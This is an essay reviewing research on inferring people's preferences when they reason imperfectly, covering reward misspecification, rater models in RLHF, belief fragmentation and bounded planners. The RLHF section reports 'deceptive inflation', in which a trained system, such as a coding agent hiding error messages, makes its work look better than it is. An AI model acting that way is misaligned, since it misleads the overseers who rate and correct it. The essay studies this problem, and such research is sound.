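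Some failures of logical omniscience are harmless by this test. Most people gave the right answer in the light-bulb experiment described earlier, so an observer that overestimated their reasoning could still work out that they wanted to be right. But in Wason's card task, far more people chose the vowel and the even number than the correct pair. An observer that treated them as a single omniscient chooser would conclude that they most wanted to turn over those two cards.

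Skalse and Abate prove that, under the stronger standard, the observer can safely be wrong only about the Boltzmann parameter, because the formula depends only on the product of that parameter and the reward. If the observer assumes 10 and the true value is 5, it infers a reward function half as large as the real one, which ranks everything in the same order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact. It also allows for other departures from the model, but only if some reward function near the person's own would explain her behaviour. That condition is hard to check in advance, and in the wager the reward function that explains her behaviour is $50 away from hers.

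Assuming that people always choose optimally is worse than assuming Boltzmann choice, because under the optimality assumption no error is safe, even by the weaker standard.

Skalse and Abate also consider an observer who is wrong about the discount rate, the factor γ by which a person values a reward less for each step she has to wait. Neither standard allows for this error in general. In 2022 they thought that if the assumed rate was close to the true one, the inferred reward function would presumably be close too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that it may not be. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. The distance can be about 0.5 however small the error in the discount rate, and reward functions that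 far apart are almost unrelated.

To see how a small error can do this, take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra term gives the person a bonus when she enters a state and deducts it when she leaves. If her discount rate is γ, the bonuses and deductions cancel out over time, apart from a constant that depends on where she starts, so the term never affects her behaviour. If her rate is instead γ′, each step leaves a remainder of (γ − γ′) · Φ(s′), discounted by how far in the future it occurs. Even if γ − γ′ is tiny, Φ can be large enough for the remainder to outweigh everything else she cares about.

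A similar result holds for errors about where actions lead. This case is closer to the problem of logical omniscience, because someone who fails to work out the consequences of an action may behave just like someone with false beliefs about how the world works. If an observer assumes her beliefs about those consequences are correct, the reward function the observer infers may not be even roughly correct, even if her mistake is slight.

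These worst-case results show that some reward function would cause problems, but not whether anyone has such a reward function. Skalse and Abate accept that an observer might avoid some of these problems by considering only a restricted set of reward functions, as long as it includes the true one.

### How much damage a small error does

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it begins with a negative result. If actions can vary continuously, then for any data and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong.

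In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, determines whether she prefers low or high numbers, and the observer assumes Boltzmann choice. This assumption is correct unless θ is below 0.001, in which case she is vastly more likely than the model implies to pick from a tiny interval around the number the observer saw. If the interval is narrow enough, her behaviour as a whole barely differs from the model. But the number the observer saw is overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, and if that number was high, the observer, who assumes Boltzmann choice, will conclude that θ is high.

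As Hong and colleagues say, nobody is likely to be biased towards exactly the actions in the data. They prove that under a further condition, called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, the condition requires that once an action starts to become less likely as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes more likely again as the parameter rises further. They admit that the condition fails in some simple navigation problems.

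They also ran experiments with simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated how often their moves would go astray. In another experiment, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players often crashed because they failed to allow for gravity. An observer then tried to infer where the pad was. Its estimates steadily improved as the researchers moved its model of the player from near-optimal play towards the imitated human play. Small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward in any of these experiments.

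Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward parameters. By that measure, a reward function can be far from twice that function, although both rank everything alike, and two tiny reward functions can be close although they rank everything in opposite orders. Using their own measure, Skalse and Abate find that no continuous model of behaviour, including Boltzmann choice, is safe against small errors in the policy. For example, under Boltzmann choice, a person who slightly prefers tea to coffee and a person who slightly prefers coffee to tea both choose almost at random, so a small error can lead an observer to confuse them.

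An observer who sees someone make nearly random choices cannot be sure whether that person hardly cares which option they get or cares a great deal and chooses unreliably.

In the wager, a small error does little harm. If she were 95 per cent sure that 8051 is composite, a program that assumed she was certain would estimate her dislike of wagers at $5 instead of $50. So the optimistic result seems about right for her case, but it is not very reassuring, because someone who can't find a number's factors may be far from certain that it has any, which makes the model's error large.

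Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared an observer who knew the bias with one who always assumed Boltzmann choice with the parameter at 10. Assuming Boltzmann choice harmed the inference far more than the biases did when the observer knew about them. In one example, a person looks only a few steps ahead, so she walks to a nearby reward and never considers a larger one further away. The observer who assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the further reward can't be much larger. She has the map but doesn't follow it far enough, so her error is a missed inference of the kind that models of limited planning try to represent.

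A program could learn a model of behaviour instead of assuming one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes this approach, partly in response to the results on misspecification. The program learns from examples how behaviour relates to reward, so no one has to decide in advance which mistakes people make. The method's guarantees require examples from people who behave in the same way as those whose rewards it will later infer. They also require someone to know the rewards in the examples, because behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants.

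### Ratings of AI output

Developers of AI systems often use ratings, rather than observed behavior, to learn what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of outputs, a program infers a reward function from their answers, and developers train the AI system to score highly on it. The usual model of the rater is again Boltzmann choice, applied to the total reward for everything the system did in each output. Under this model, the rater knows what the system did and how good it was.

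In 2024, Lang and colleagues dropped part of this assumption by modeling a rater who sees only part of what happened. The rater forms a probability distribution over the rest and judges the output by its expected total reward. If the program ignores the rater's limited view, it infers a reward for how good the output looks to the rater. Training on that reward can lead to two kinds of failure. In "deceptive inflation", the system's work looks better than it is, as when a coding agent hides error messages. In "overjustification", the system gives up some real quality to make its good work more visible.

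This rater lacks facts, but she reasons perfectly about the facts she has. Her credences are correct under the model, given what she sees, and she calculates the expected reward without error. If the output is a mathematical proof and she can see all of it, the problem disappears under this model, even if no human could check the proof.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on this work but gives a different reason for the partial view: people may lack the time and capacity to assess everything a system does. It represents this limit as missing observations. That is reasonable for a rater who reads the first page of a long log and stops, but it fits less well for a second rater who reads every line of a proof and overlooks a gap. Treating the gap as hidden from her might predict her rating correctly, but it would suggest the wrong remedy.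 Showing the first rater the rest of the log would help, but the second has already seen the whole proof and needs more time or an explanation.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a program that learns from people's preferences when parts of the situation are hidden and its model of how things change is inexact. It shows that the resulting bias shrinks roughly with the square root of the error in beliefs about the hidden state, so cutting that error to a quarter roughly halves the bias. These beliefs are again about facts, such as what state the world is in.

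Raters can also be wrong about the AI system itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who assumes that the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the car still drives a little clumsily on that road after training, it may go over the edge.

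In their model, a rater judges each action by how well things would go if the system then behaved as she expects. Suppose a risky action leads to a choice between a move that gains 10 and a move that loses 10, while the safe action yields 0. If the rater thinks the system will choose the losing move 10 per cent of the time, she values the risky action at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and recommends it. If the system actually chooses the losing move 60 per cent of the time, the risky action is worth −2.

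Dandekar and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the harm. Suppose a rater's estimate of the value of one action in one state differs by δ from the estimate that would lead to the best training result. Under simplifying assumptions, such as noiseless ratings, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected reward. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 reduces expected reward by at most 10. In a study with human raters, they found that changing what people believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

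The rater is again missing a fact, namely how the system will behave. In the model, she correctly calculates the value of every action given her belief about that behavior.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, come closest to representing missed inferences. They describe an output by its features, such as whether a proof is correct, and let the rater judge it by the features she believes it has. Her beliefs may be wrong because she has not seen everything, or because she cannot work out the features from what she has seen, as when she reads a whole proof and can't tell whether it is correct. In effect, the program assigns her the credence she actually has, as it should have done for the woman with the wager.

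Lang and Forré prove a guarantee that applies if the assumed model of the rater's beliefs "covers" her real beliefs, meaning roughly that it is rich enough to represent them. Standard RLHF uses the true features in place of the believed ones, so the guarantee fails whenever the two differ, and the program again learns to reward what looks good. Weak-to-strong generalisation makes the same substitution and relies on the learning process to find the right reward function anyway.

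Their model does not explain why a rater believes that a proof is correct, or which gaps she would notice if she had another hour to check it. Anyone using the model must specify what she believes about each output, and for outputs that are hard to check, this requires knowing which inferences she would miss.

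## The case for keeping logical omniscience as an idealisation

No defender of logical omniscience thinks that the woman with the wager could have named the factors of 8051. Some hold that the possible-worlds model can still explain her choice if we do not treat all her information as available to her at once. Others accept that real people fall short of the model and keep it as a standard of good reasoning. A program built to help her could use the first idea to explain why she picked B and the second to work out that A would have been better.

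### Beliefs as explanations of action

Stalnaker (1984), in *Inquiry*, identifies beliefs by their role in explaining what people do. On his account, to believe a claim is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that claim and your other beliefs were true. A woman who wants to stay dry and believes it is raining takes an umbrella, because an umbrella keeps her dry in worlds where it is raining.

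Suppose that X and Y are true at exactly the same worlds. An action that would satisfy an agent's desires in the X-worlds would also satisfy them in the Y-worlds, so believing X and believing Y dispose her to do the same things. If beliefs differ only in what they dispose people to do, she has a single belief, and its content is that set of worlds.

On Stalnaker's causal account of belief, in good conditions we believe X only if X is true, and because X or something that entails it is true. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, point out that belief is then closed under entailment, because if X entails Y, a state that occurs only when X is true also occurs only when Y is true. Similarly, a fuel gauge that indicates at least 20 litres also indicates at least 10, without doing any arithmetic. Bjerring and Tang reject Stalnaker's solution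 to the problem of logical omniscience, but agree that this account of belief, if correct, gives a better reason than mathematical elegance for using sets of worlds.

The picture also covers creatures without language. In *The Problem of Deduction*, Stalnaker (2012) uses the same pattern of belief and desire to explain both deliberate inquiry and the unreflective behaviour of dogs and children. We can explain why a dog waits by the door at six by saying that it expects its owner, without supposing that it has a sentence in mind.

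### Not knowing what a sentence says

People act differently on sentences that are true at the same possible worlds. Someone who agrees at once that 2 + 2 = 4 may say she doesn't know whether 8051 is composite. Stalnaker replies that she lacks a different piece of information, namely that the sentence "8051 is composite" expresses a truth. English speakers could have used those words to say something false, so the sentence expresses a falsehood at some possible worlds, even though 8051 is composite at all of them.

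Schwarz gives the example of a man walking around in a T-shirt who says that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works.

The standard theory of choice can then describe the wager. If the woman treats A as a bet that the sentence is true, A pays in some of the worlds she considers possible and not in others, so she can value it at $50 without violating any axiom of probability.

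Stalnaker saw that this account could not work alone. Suppose he knows that each axiom of some logical system expresses a truth, and that its rules lead only from truths to truths. These facts are about sentences, but every theorem of the system also expresses a truth at every world where they hold. If his knowledge is closed under entailment, he knows that each theorem is true, and he admits that he doesn't. Arithmetic raises the same problem. The truth of "8051 is composite" follows from what the digits stand for, how multiplication works and what "composite" means, and the woman may know all of this.

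### Several states of belief

Stalnaker's other idea is fragmentation, the view that a person has several separate belief states, each used in different circumstances. Bjerring and Tang cite an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible world fits all three beliefs. But if Lewis relied on different ones in different situations, each of his belief states could be consistent.

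In this theory, each fragment is a set of worlds, so a person believes everything that follows from what she believes within one fragment. She need not believe what follows only from two fragments together. She might believe that it is raining in one fragment and that rain will cancel the match in another, and still set off for the stadium. Reasoning means combining the fragments. *In Defence of Logical Omniscience*, a University of Tartu thesis that defends Stalnaker, describes reasoning as integrating dispositions to act.

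In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) explain the idea with phone books. In the early 1980s, hackers prized reverse phone books, which listed people by number instead of by name. These contained the same entries as ordinary phone books, but they let hackers quickly find out who had a given number. Memory can be similar. In one of their examples, Jack can tell you at once which flat Beatrice Ogden lives in, but he gets stuck if you ask who lives in flat 23-H.

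We cannot describe Jack's state of mind just by listing what he believes. If he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should be able to answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore use an access table, which pairs each prompt or task with the information available for it.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021), each row of the table contains a full probability function over possible worlds. Under the paper's Fragmented Choice Rule, a person in condition c should maximise expected utility according to P_c, the probability function in the row for c. If the table has only one row, this is the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility.

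If the woman cares only about money and the alternative is still $60 for certain, a table for the 8051 wager might look like this.

| Condition | Credence that "8051 is composite" is true | Value of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees only the offer | 0.5 | $50 | B |
| Someone reminds her that 8051 = 90² − 7² | 0.9 | $90 | A |
| Someone asks her to multiply 83 by 97 first | 1 | $100 | A |

In the second row, we assume she learned at school that a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), and will probably remember it. Every row represents her as reasoning perfectly about its information and wanting the same thing. Her choice of B is rational given the information available to her at the time.

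Elga and Rayo do not claim that the rows correspond to parts of the brain, so two people could store information quite differently and have the same table. This is convenient for a program that observes only behaviour, but it leaves open how many rows to use. A table with too few rows misses real differences in what a person does, while one with a row for every choice just lists her choices and explains nothing. Elga and Rayo recommend a balance but offer no formula for finding it.

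### Missing remote consequences but not obvious ones

Elga and Rayo object to letting people's credences break the axioms of probability. This might be a simpler way to get the same result, but they argue that it would permit too much. A rational person can overlook a difficult theorem, but she should not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. The Linda experiment shows that people sometimes make such mistakes, but they are mistakes even by everyday standards.

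It is hard to rule out only the obvious mistakes. Let q be a person's credences in sentences, and suppose that each sentence in a chain obviously entails the next. If she respects every step, then:

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

So q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), even if nobody could see directly that A₁ entails Aₙ. A person with a single set of credences cannot respect every obvious entailment without respecting many that are far from obvious. With an access table, she can respect different obvious entailments in different rows. Elga and Rayo require only that, in each row, words like "and" and "not" work normally for the sentences she is attending to.

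They illustrate this with Dr Watson, whom Professor Moriarty's associate offers a bet for £5. It pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

Watson at first thinks the sentence might well be true. He then examines its parts and finds that "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is, and "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is. The remaining part is true exactly when S and W are not both true, so the whole sentence is a contradiction. At each step, he updates every row of his table on the new information by the ordinary rule for learning from evidence. He ends up giving the sentence probability 0 and declines the bet.

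In the simple model, learning a logical truth rules out no worlds. Here, Watson learns something because he rules out worlds where the words in Moriarty's sentence work abnormally. Elga and Rayo add that thinking about part of the sentence is an act, which Watson should choose if its expected utility is high enough.

Theories that let equivalent sentences have different credences also need a new account of choice. Suppose a pianist can press a key with the ring finger of her left hand. This option can be described as using the second finger from the left or the fourth finger from the right. If the two descriptions can have different expected utilities, which one should she go by? Elga and Rayo think there may be a good answer. A theory based on sets of worlds does not need one, because both descriptions pick out the same set.

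### Omniscience as a standard

For some purposes, it is best to assume that people reason perfectly. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe a puzzle in which Alice and Betty each draw three cards from a pack of seven, and Eve, an eavesdropper, gets the last one. Alice and Betty must tell each other their cards through public announcements, without Eve learning who holds any of the other cards. It makes sense to check the puzzle's solution against a logically omniscient Eve, because an Eve who reasons less well would not find out more. But if Betty reasons less well than the model assumes, she may fail to learn Alice's cards. Likewise, a program that infers a person's preferences relies on her having drawn the conclusions it attributes to her.

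In *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, Smithies (2015) argues that rationality requires logical omniscience. In his view, our justification for beliefs about logic comes from the logical facts, not from our experience, reasoning or understanding. Experience can enable or prevent such a belief, but it does not justify it. If we extend this to arithmetic, the woman with the wager already had justification for being certain that A would pay, but was unable to use it. We can still call her reasonable in the everyday sense.

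A defender must also claim that the preferences worth serving are those a person would have after perfect reasoning, because a standard for belief doesn't tell us whose preferences to serve, or which ones. The wager makes this claim attractive. The woman wants money, and A would have brought her $40 more than B. If someone showed her the factors, she would wish she had picked A, and she would hardly complain that they had changed her values. A program that kept choosing B for her because she picks B would be helping her repeat a mistake.

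This claim is about the target of the inference, and is separate from the claim that people already behave as perfect reasoners would. To help the woman, a program could first interpret her choice using the credence of 0.5 that she actually had, and infer that she cares about money. It could then use its own knowledge of the factors to recommend A. The program that attributed a dislike of wagers to her went wrong at the first step, by assuming that she had the ideal credence when she chose. Perfect reasoning later would not correct this error, because someone who reasons perfectly about how to satisfy a strong dislike of wagers still turns down A.

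A person who accepts omniscience as a standard has a special reason not to assume it when interpreting behaviour. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, shows how one model can contain both explicit and implicit beliefs. An agent's explicit beliefs are a list of sentences, which need not include everything that follows from them. Her implicit beliefs are whatever holds in all the situations compatible with that list and with what everyone takes for granted. For example, if p is on her list and everyone takes for granted that p implies q, she implicitly believes q, even if q is not on the list. A program could use her explicit beliefs to predict what she does and her implicit beliefs to advise her. It would still need to know which implicit beliefs she had time to make explicit before she acted.

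The appeal to perfect reasoning also needs care. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, but has left the answer on a note nearby. Watson should look at the note, even though a logically omniscient Watson wouldn't bother because he would already know the answer. Likewise, a woman who could factor any number instantly would have no use for a calculator, but it would be foolish to take the real woman's calculator away for that reason. A defender of the idealisation should instead ask what her ideal self would want for someone with her actual limits. Answering that requires knowing those limits, so even someone who cares only about ideal preferences has to model how people really reason.

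### Understanding a theorem without knowing it

In the early 1990s, Andrew Wiles was certain of the axioms of arithmetic but not yet of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he later proved. He surely understood every word of the theorem, so it sounds odd to say that he didn't know what it meant.

Stalnaker can reply that Wiles lacked knowledge only in a technical sense. He understood the parts of the sentence and how they fitted together, but had not combined this information to work out which set of worlds the sentence expressed. A drawback of this reply is that it implies nobody fully knows what an unproved conjecture means. It also relies mostly on fragmentation. Schwarz once explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 if the sum of its digits is. He writes that he never told her anything she didn't know, even about the meanings of words; she only needed help putting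 together what she knew.

Some mistakes do not seem to concern language. Bjerring and Tang report that the philosopher Hartry Field compares two people. One believes that a 60-degree angle can be trisected, presumably using only a ruler and compass, and the other believes that a certain map needs more than four colours. Both beliefs are false at every possible world, so the simple theory gives them the same content, the empty set. Yet the two people act differently, since one reaches for a compass and the other for coloured pencils. Field doubts that attitudes to sentences, or separate fragments of belief, could explain the difference.

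Elga and Rayo discuss a similar objection about the logician Gottlob Frege, who wrongly believed that every concept has an extension, roughly the set of things that fall under it. They agree that this belief was about extensions and not about words, but they think it showed mainly in what Frege said and which arguments he accepted. A table can predict this behaviour if its rows contain suitable information about sentences, without any row giving credence to an impossible claim. This seems right for Frege, but it is less convincing for the person with the compass, unless we can explain what he draws by other beliefs of his that are false but could have been true.

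### Omniscience within a fragment

Bjerring and Tang's main objection is that fragmentation reduces the problem without removing it. If a person knows certain premises and rules of inference within one fragment, she also knows everything that follows from them, however long the proof. Even two premises and the usual rules for "not" and "if" yield extremely complicated theorems. In our example, a schoolteacher could explain in one lesson what digits stand for, how to multiply and what a composite number is. A person who has all this information in one fragment knows that 8051 is composite.

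We could divide her mind further, so that the rules and the premises are never in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang find this psychologically unrealistic, and it makes ordinary competence at reasoning hard to explain. Someone who believes that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, might fail to conclude that Rome has many fountains because the rule for "if" is in a different fragment.

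Alternatively, she might know a rule in general without recognising a particular case of it, as often happens to students with complicated formulas. Bjerring and Tang answer that students usually fail because they haven't grasped the form of the sentence, but she understands the sentences involved, so her failure would need another explanation.

Elga and Rayo can also reply that a person need respect an entailment only among sentences she is attending to. They compare this to seeing a forest without noticing each tree. Bjerring and Tang respond with a sentence built entirely from parts she is attending to, such as "S₂ and (S₁ and S₂)". If she has S₁, S₂ and the rule for "and" in mind, it is unclear why she would not be attending to this sentence too.

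A defender could also say that most people have no general rule of multiplication in any row. They know how to multiply, and they work out each product when asked. Elga and Rayo describe a similar gap between skill and belief in cyclists, who typically begin a right turn by steering left, although most would say they steer right. This may well be true of many people who can do sums. But the schoolteacher does know the general rule, as do the first-year logic students Bjerring and Tang mention, and neither is logically omniscient even about that subject. Bjerring and Tang seem to be right on this point.

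Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds, but still crude. He describes making a chess move without noticing that his opponent could then checkmate him in two moves, even though he knew how each piece could move. A player like him can easily combine two or three such facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight, and no fragmentation model he knows of explains why. He suspects that information is often stored in the wrong form or is hard to find. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* treats representation processing as a separate approach to limited access rather than another kind of fragmentation.

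Critics have also called fragmentation ad hoc, since a theorist can postulate a new fragment whenever someone misses an inference. *A Logic of Topic-sensitive and Fragmented Hyperintensional Belief* responds by deriving the fragments from topics, so that a person uses only the information relevant to what a claim is about. This gives fragments a principled basis, but it requires distinguishing claims that are true at the same worlds, which Stalnaker wanted to avoid.

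### What the model predicts about choices

Even if fragmentation is not a complete theory of reasoning, a program could use it to infer a reward function. The simplest version has one reward function R and a separate probability function for each condition c:

EU_c(a) = Σ_w P_c(w) · R(a, w)

Here R(a, w) is the reward that action a would bring in world w. The program then assumes Boltzmann choice, using these expected utilities. A prompt can change P_c but not R, so in this model a hint can change what someone chooses only through the information it makes available.

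This makes the model testable. After multiplying 83 by 97, the woman should nearly always pick A if she cares only about money, but still nearly always pick B if she has the strong dislike of wagers considered earlier. A single choice of A after the hint is therefore strong evidence that she cares only about money. The reward function inferred from her choices after the hint should also fit her choices without it, once the program allows for her lower credence in those cases.

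The model also applies to framing effects. Suppose a patient prefers surgery after reading about survival and radiation after reading about deaths, only because she doesn't think of one description when she reads the other. The model predicts that the original wording will stop affecting her choice once she sees both sets of figures and recognises that they are equivalent. If the wording still affects it, and she isn't inferring anything further from the doctor's choice of words, a single reward function can't explain her choices.

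Elga and Rayo mention that each row could have its own value function as well as its own credences. That would cover patients whose values really depend on the description. But if a program can freely change both from row to row, it can explain any choice by a change in belief or a change in value, and it can no longer use the hint to work out which explanation is right. The experiment with 83 and 97 is informative because R is fixed.

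The program also has to fill in the rows, and choices she makes without a hint don't settle whether she is unsure about 8051 or dislikes wagers. Even with a correct row for 8051, the program can't predict how likely she is to find the factors of 7387, or what she would do with another five minutes. For that, it would need a model of how she searches for factors and when she gives up.

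## Modelling a person who plans with limited computation

Suppose the woman with the wager looks for factors of 8051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2. She will succeed at the 23rd division, when she reaches 83. If she gives up after ten, she still won't know whether 8051 is composite, and $60 for certain will look better than the wager. A program that modelled how she searches and when she stops could explain her choice by a simple desire for money.

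The second main response to the problem rests on the idea that we can describe people's values simply if we model their planning realistically. Odd tastes, such as a dislike of bets about factors, appear only when a model assumes people have done calculations they haven't.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a further reason to expect simplicity. He argues that we derive many of our preferences, which look endlessly varied, from more basic ones. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy. On this account, the value a person places on an outcome is its worth to her in itself plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she cares about. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −50 and thinks a vaccine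 would cut her risk from 20 to 10 per cent. If being vaccinated means nothing to her in itself, she values the vaccine at 5. If she misjudged its effect, she would value it differently, but she would want to avoid flu just as much.

De Font-Reaulx's formula still assumes that Miriam does the sum correctly. To allow for people who don't finish the sum, we need a planner that can stop early.

### Running a limited planner backwards

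The general scheme has four steps.

1. Choose a hypothesis about the person, consisting of a reward function R, beliefs b and a computation budget n. The budget might be a number of divisions, or of chess positions examined.
2. Run a planner that searches until it has used up the budget and then acts on what it has found, usually with some noise.
3. Compare its actions with those observed, by calculating how probable the planner makes them.
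4. Do the same for other hypotheses, and update on all three components together:

P(R, b, n | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, b, n) · P(R, b, n)

Assuming logical omniscience amounts to fixing n at infinity.

In the wager example, the program considers budgets of 10 and 30 divisions, along with the earlier "plain money" and "dislike" hypotheses, and gives each of the four combinations a prior probability of 25 per cent. The Boltzmann parameter is still 10, and her credence that the number is composite is still 0.5 if she finds no factor, although how confident she ought to be after ten failed divisions is a separate question. Someone then offers her a second wager on the same terms, about 8057. This is 7 × 1151, so she would find a factor at the fourth division. Suppose she turns down the wager on 8051 and accepts the one on 8057.

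| Hypothesis | Probability of refusing 8051 | Probability of accepting 8057 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain money, 10 divisions | 0.731 | 0.982 | 0.718 | 93% |
| Plain money, 30 divisions | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 2% |
| Dislike, 10 divisions | 0.9999 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 2% |
| Dislike, 30 divisions | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 2% |

The program can also predict new choices. The smallest prime factor of 7387 is also 83, so she will probably refuse a wager on 7387, but she would probably accept if she had time for another 13 divisions.

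If she had refused both wagers, the program would have assigned dislike a probability of over 99 per cent. A budget of three divisions would also explain both refusals fairly well, without any dislike, but the program can only choose among the planners we give it, and we didn't include one with that budget.

### Assuming the biases or learning them

Evans and colleagues used an early version of this scheme that inferred reward, beliefs and biases together but had no computation budget. The walkers on their restaurant map, described earlier, use hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. This makes people change their minds as rewards get closer. If k = 1 and each step is a day, they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). "Naive" walkers don't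 foresee such changes of mind, so they take the shortest route to the vegetarian café and give in to the doughnut shop on the way. "Sophisticated" walkers foresee them and take a longer route to avoid the shop.

To test the model, Evans and colleagues compared its inferences with people's. In one experiment, a walker ate at a doughnut chain twice and at the café once, after a detour around the doughnut shop. The model assigned a probability of 59 per cent to a preference for the café, and 54 per cent of 50 people agreed, although counting meals would suggest a preference for doughnuts. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations of a single walk and found giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, the most plausible. A further 71 people wrote their own explanations of two walks without knowing whether the walker had accurate beliefs. For both walks, their three most common kinds of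 explanation were also the model's top three.

These results suggest that the model's inferences from behaviour resemble people's. They cannot show whether those inferences are correct, because the walkers were invented and had no real preferences to check them against. The 54 per cent figure also has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split.

The model also depends on someone choosing the right bias to put in. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline despite working through the night. A program that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student could do more of it.

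Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. Because data alone isn't enough to separate a planner from a reward function, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person's reward function is known for some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal, trying each in turn. They represented the planner with a neural network whose design imitates value iteration, a standard method that calculates how good each position is from how good its neighbours are.

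They tested this on twelve kinds of simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids: an optimal planner, five biased ones, and a noisy version of each. The program inferred a reward function from their behaviour, and the researchers measured what share of the maximum reward an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred function. On average, the program reached 67 per cent when it assumed optimal behaviour and 80 per cent when it assumed Boltzmann choice. Learning the planner raised this to 90 per cent when some rewards were known, and to 86 per cent when the program instead assumed that people are close to optimal. The 86 per cent fell to about 3 per cent when the researchers left out the step that started the network off as a near-optimal planner.

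However, the network was only an approximate planner. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner reached 98 per cent and the learned ones only about 87. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. This seems too pessimistic, because the exact planner averaged only 72 per cent across all twelve kinds of people and did very badly with some of the noisy ones. But learning helped little with the bias that most resembles a computation budget. For noiseless people who looked only a few steps ahead, learning reached 81 to 83 per cent, while assuming optimality reached 83.

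### Search that stops too early

A person with limited computation can try to achieve a goal and fail completely. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one example, someone who wants the blue gem uses her first key on a door that brings her closer to it. She hasn't noticed that she needed to collect two other keys first, and now she can never reach the gem. Some earlier methods assumed that people can always achieve their goals, so they could not account for such a case.

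In the model, the person draws a random budget for how many states she will examine before acting. The budget averages 38 states in the main simulations. She searches until it runs out, heads for a state that looked promising, and searches again when she gets there or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps several guesses about her goal and current plan, extends each guess only when she has taken more actions than it covers, and drops guesses that her actions contradict.

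Modelling the person as a bounded planner also relaxes the assumption that the observer is logically omniscient. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice must work out the best course of action for every goal the person might have, while one who assumes the person searches only briefly can simulate them with short searches. In the maze, the bounded-planner method needed 0.86 seconds per step on average, compared with 154 seconds for the Boltzmann observer.

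Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method in four settings. The table shows how often the observer's best guess was right after seeing three quarters of the person's actions. They told the "assisted" Boltzmann observer in advance which states the person would visit, information no real observer could have.

| Setting | Possible goals | Bounded planner | Boltzmann | Assisted Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
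| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The unassisted Boltzmann observer's guesses were random in two settings because its calculations hadn't finished. The assisted version did better than the bounded planner by this stage, though often worse earlier. So the table is mainly evidence that the bounded model saves computation.

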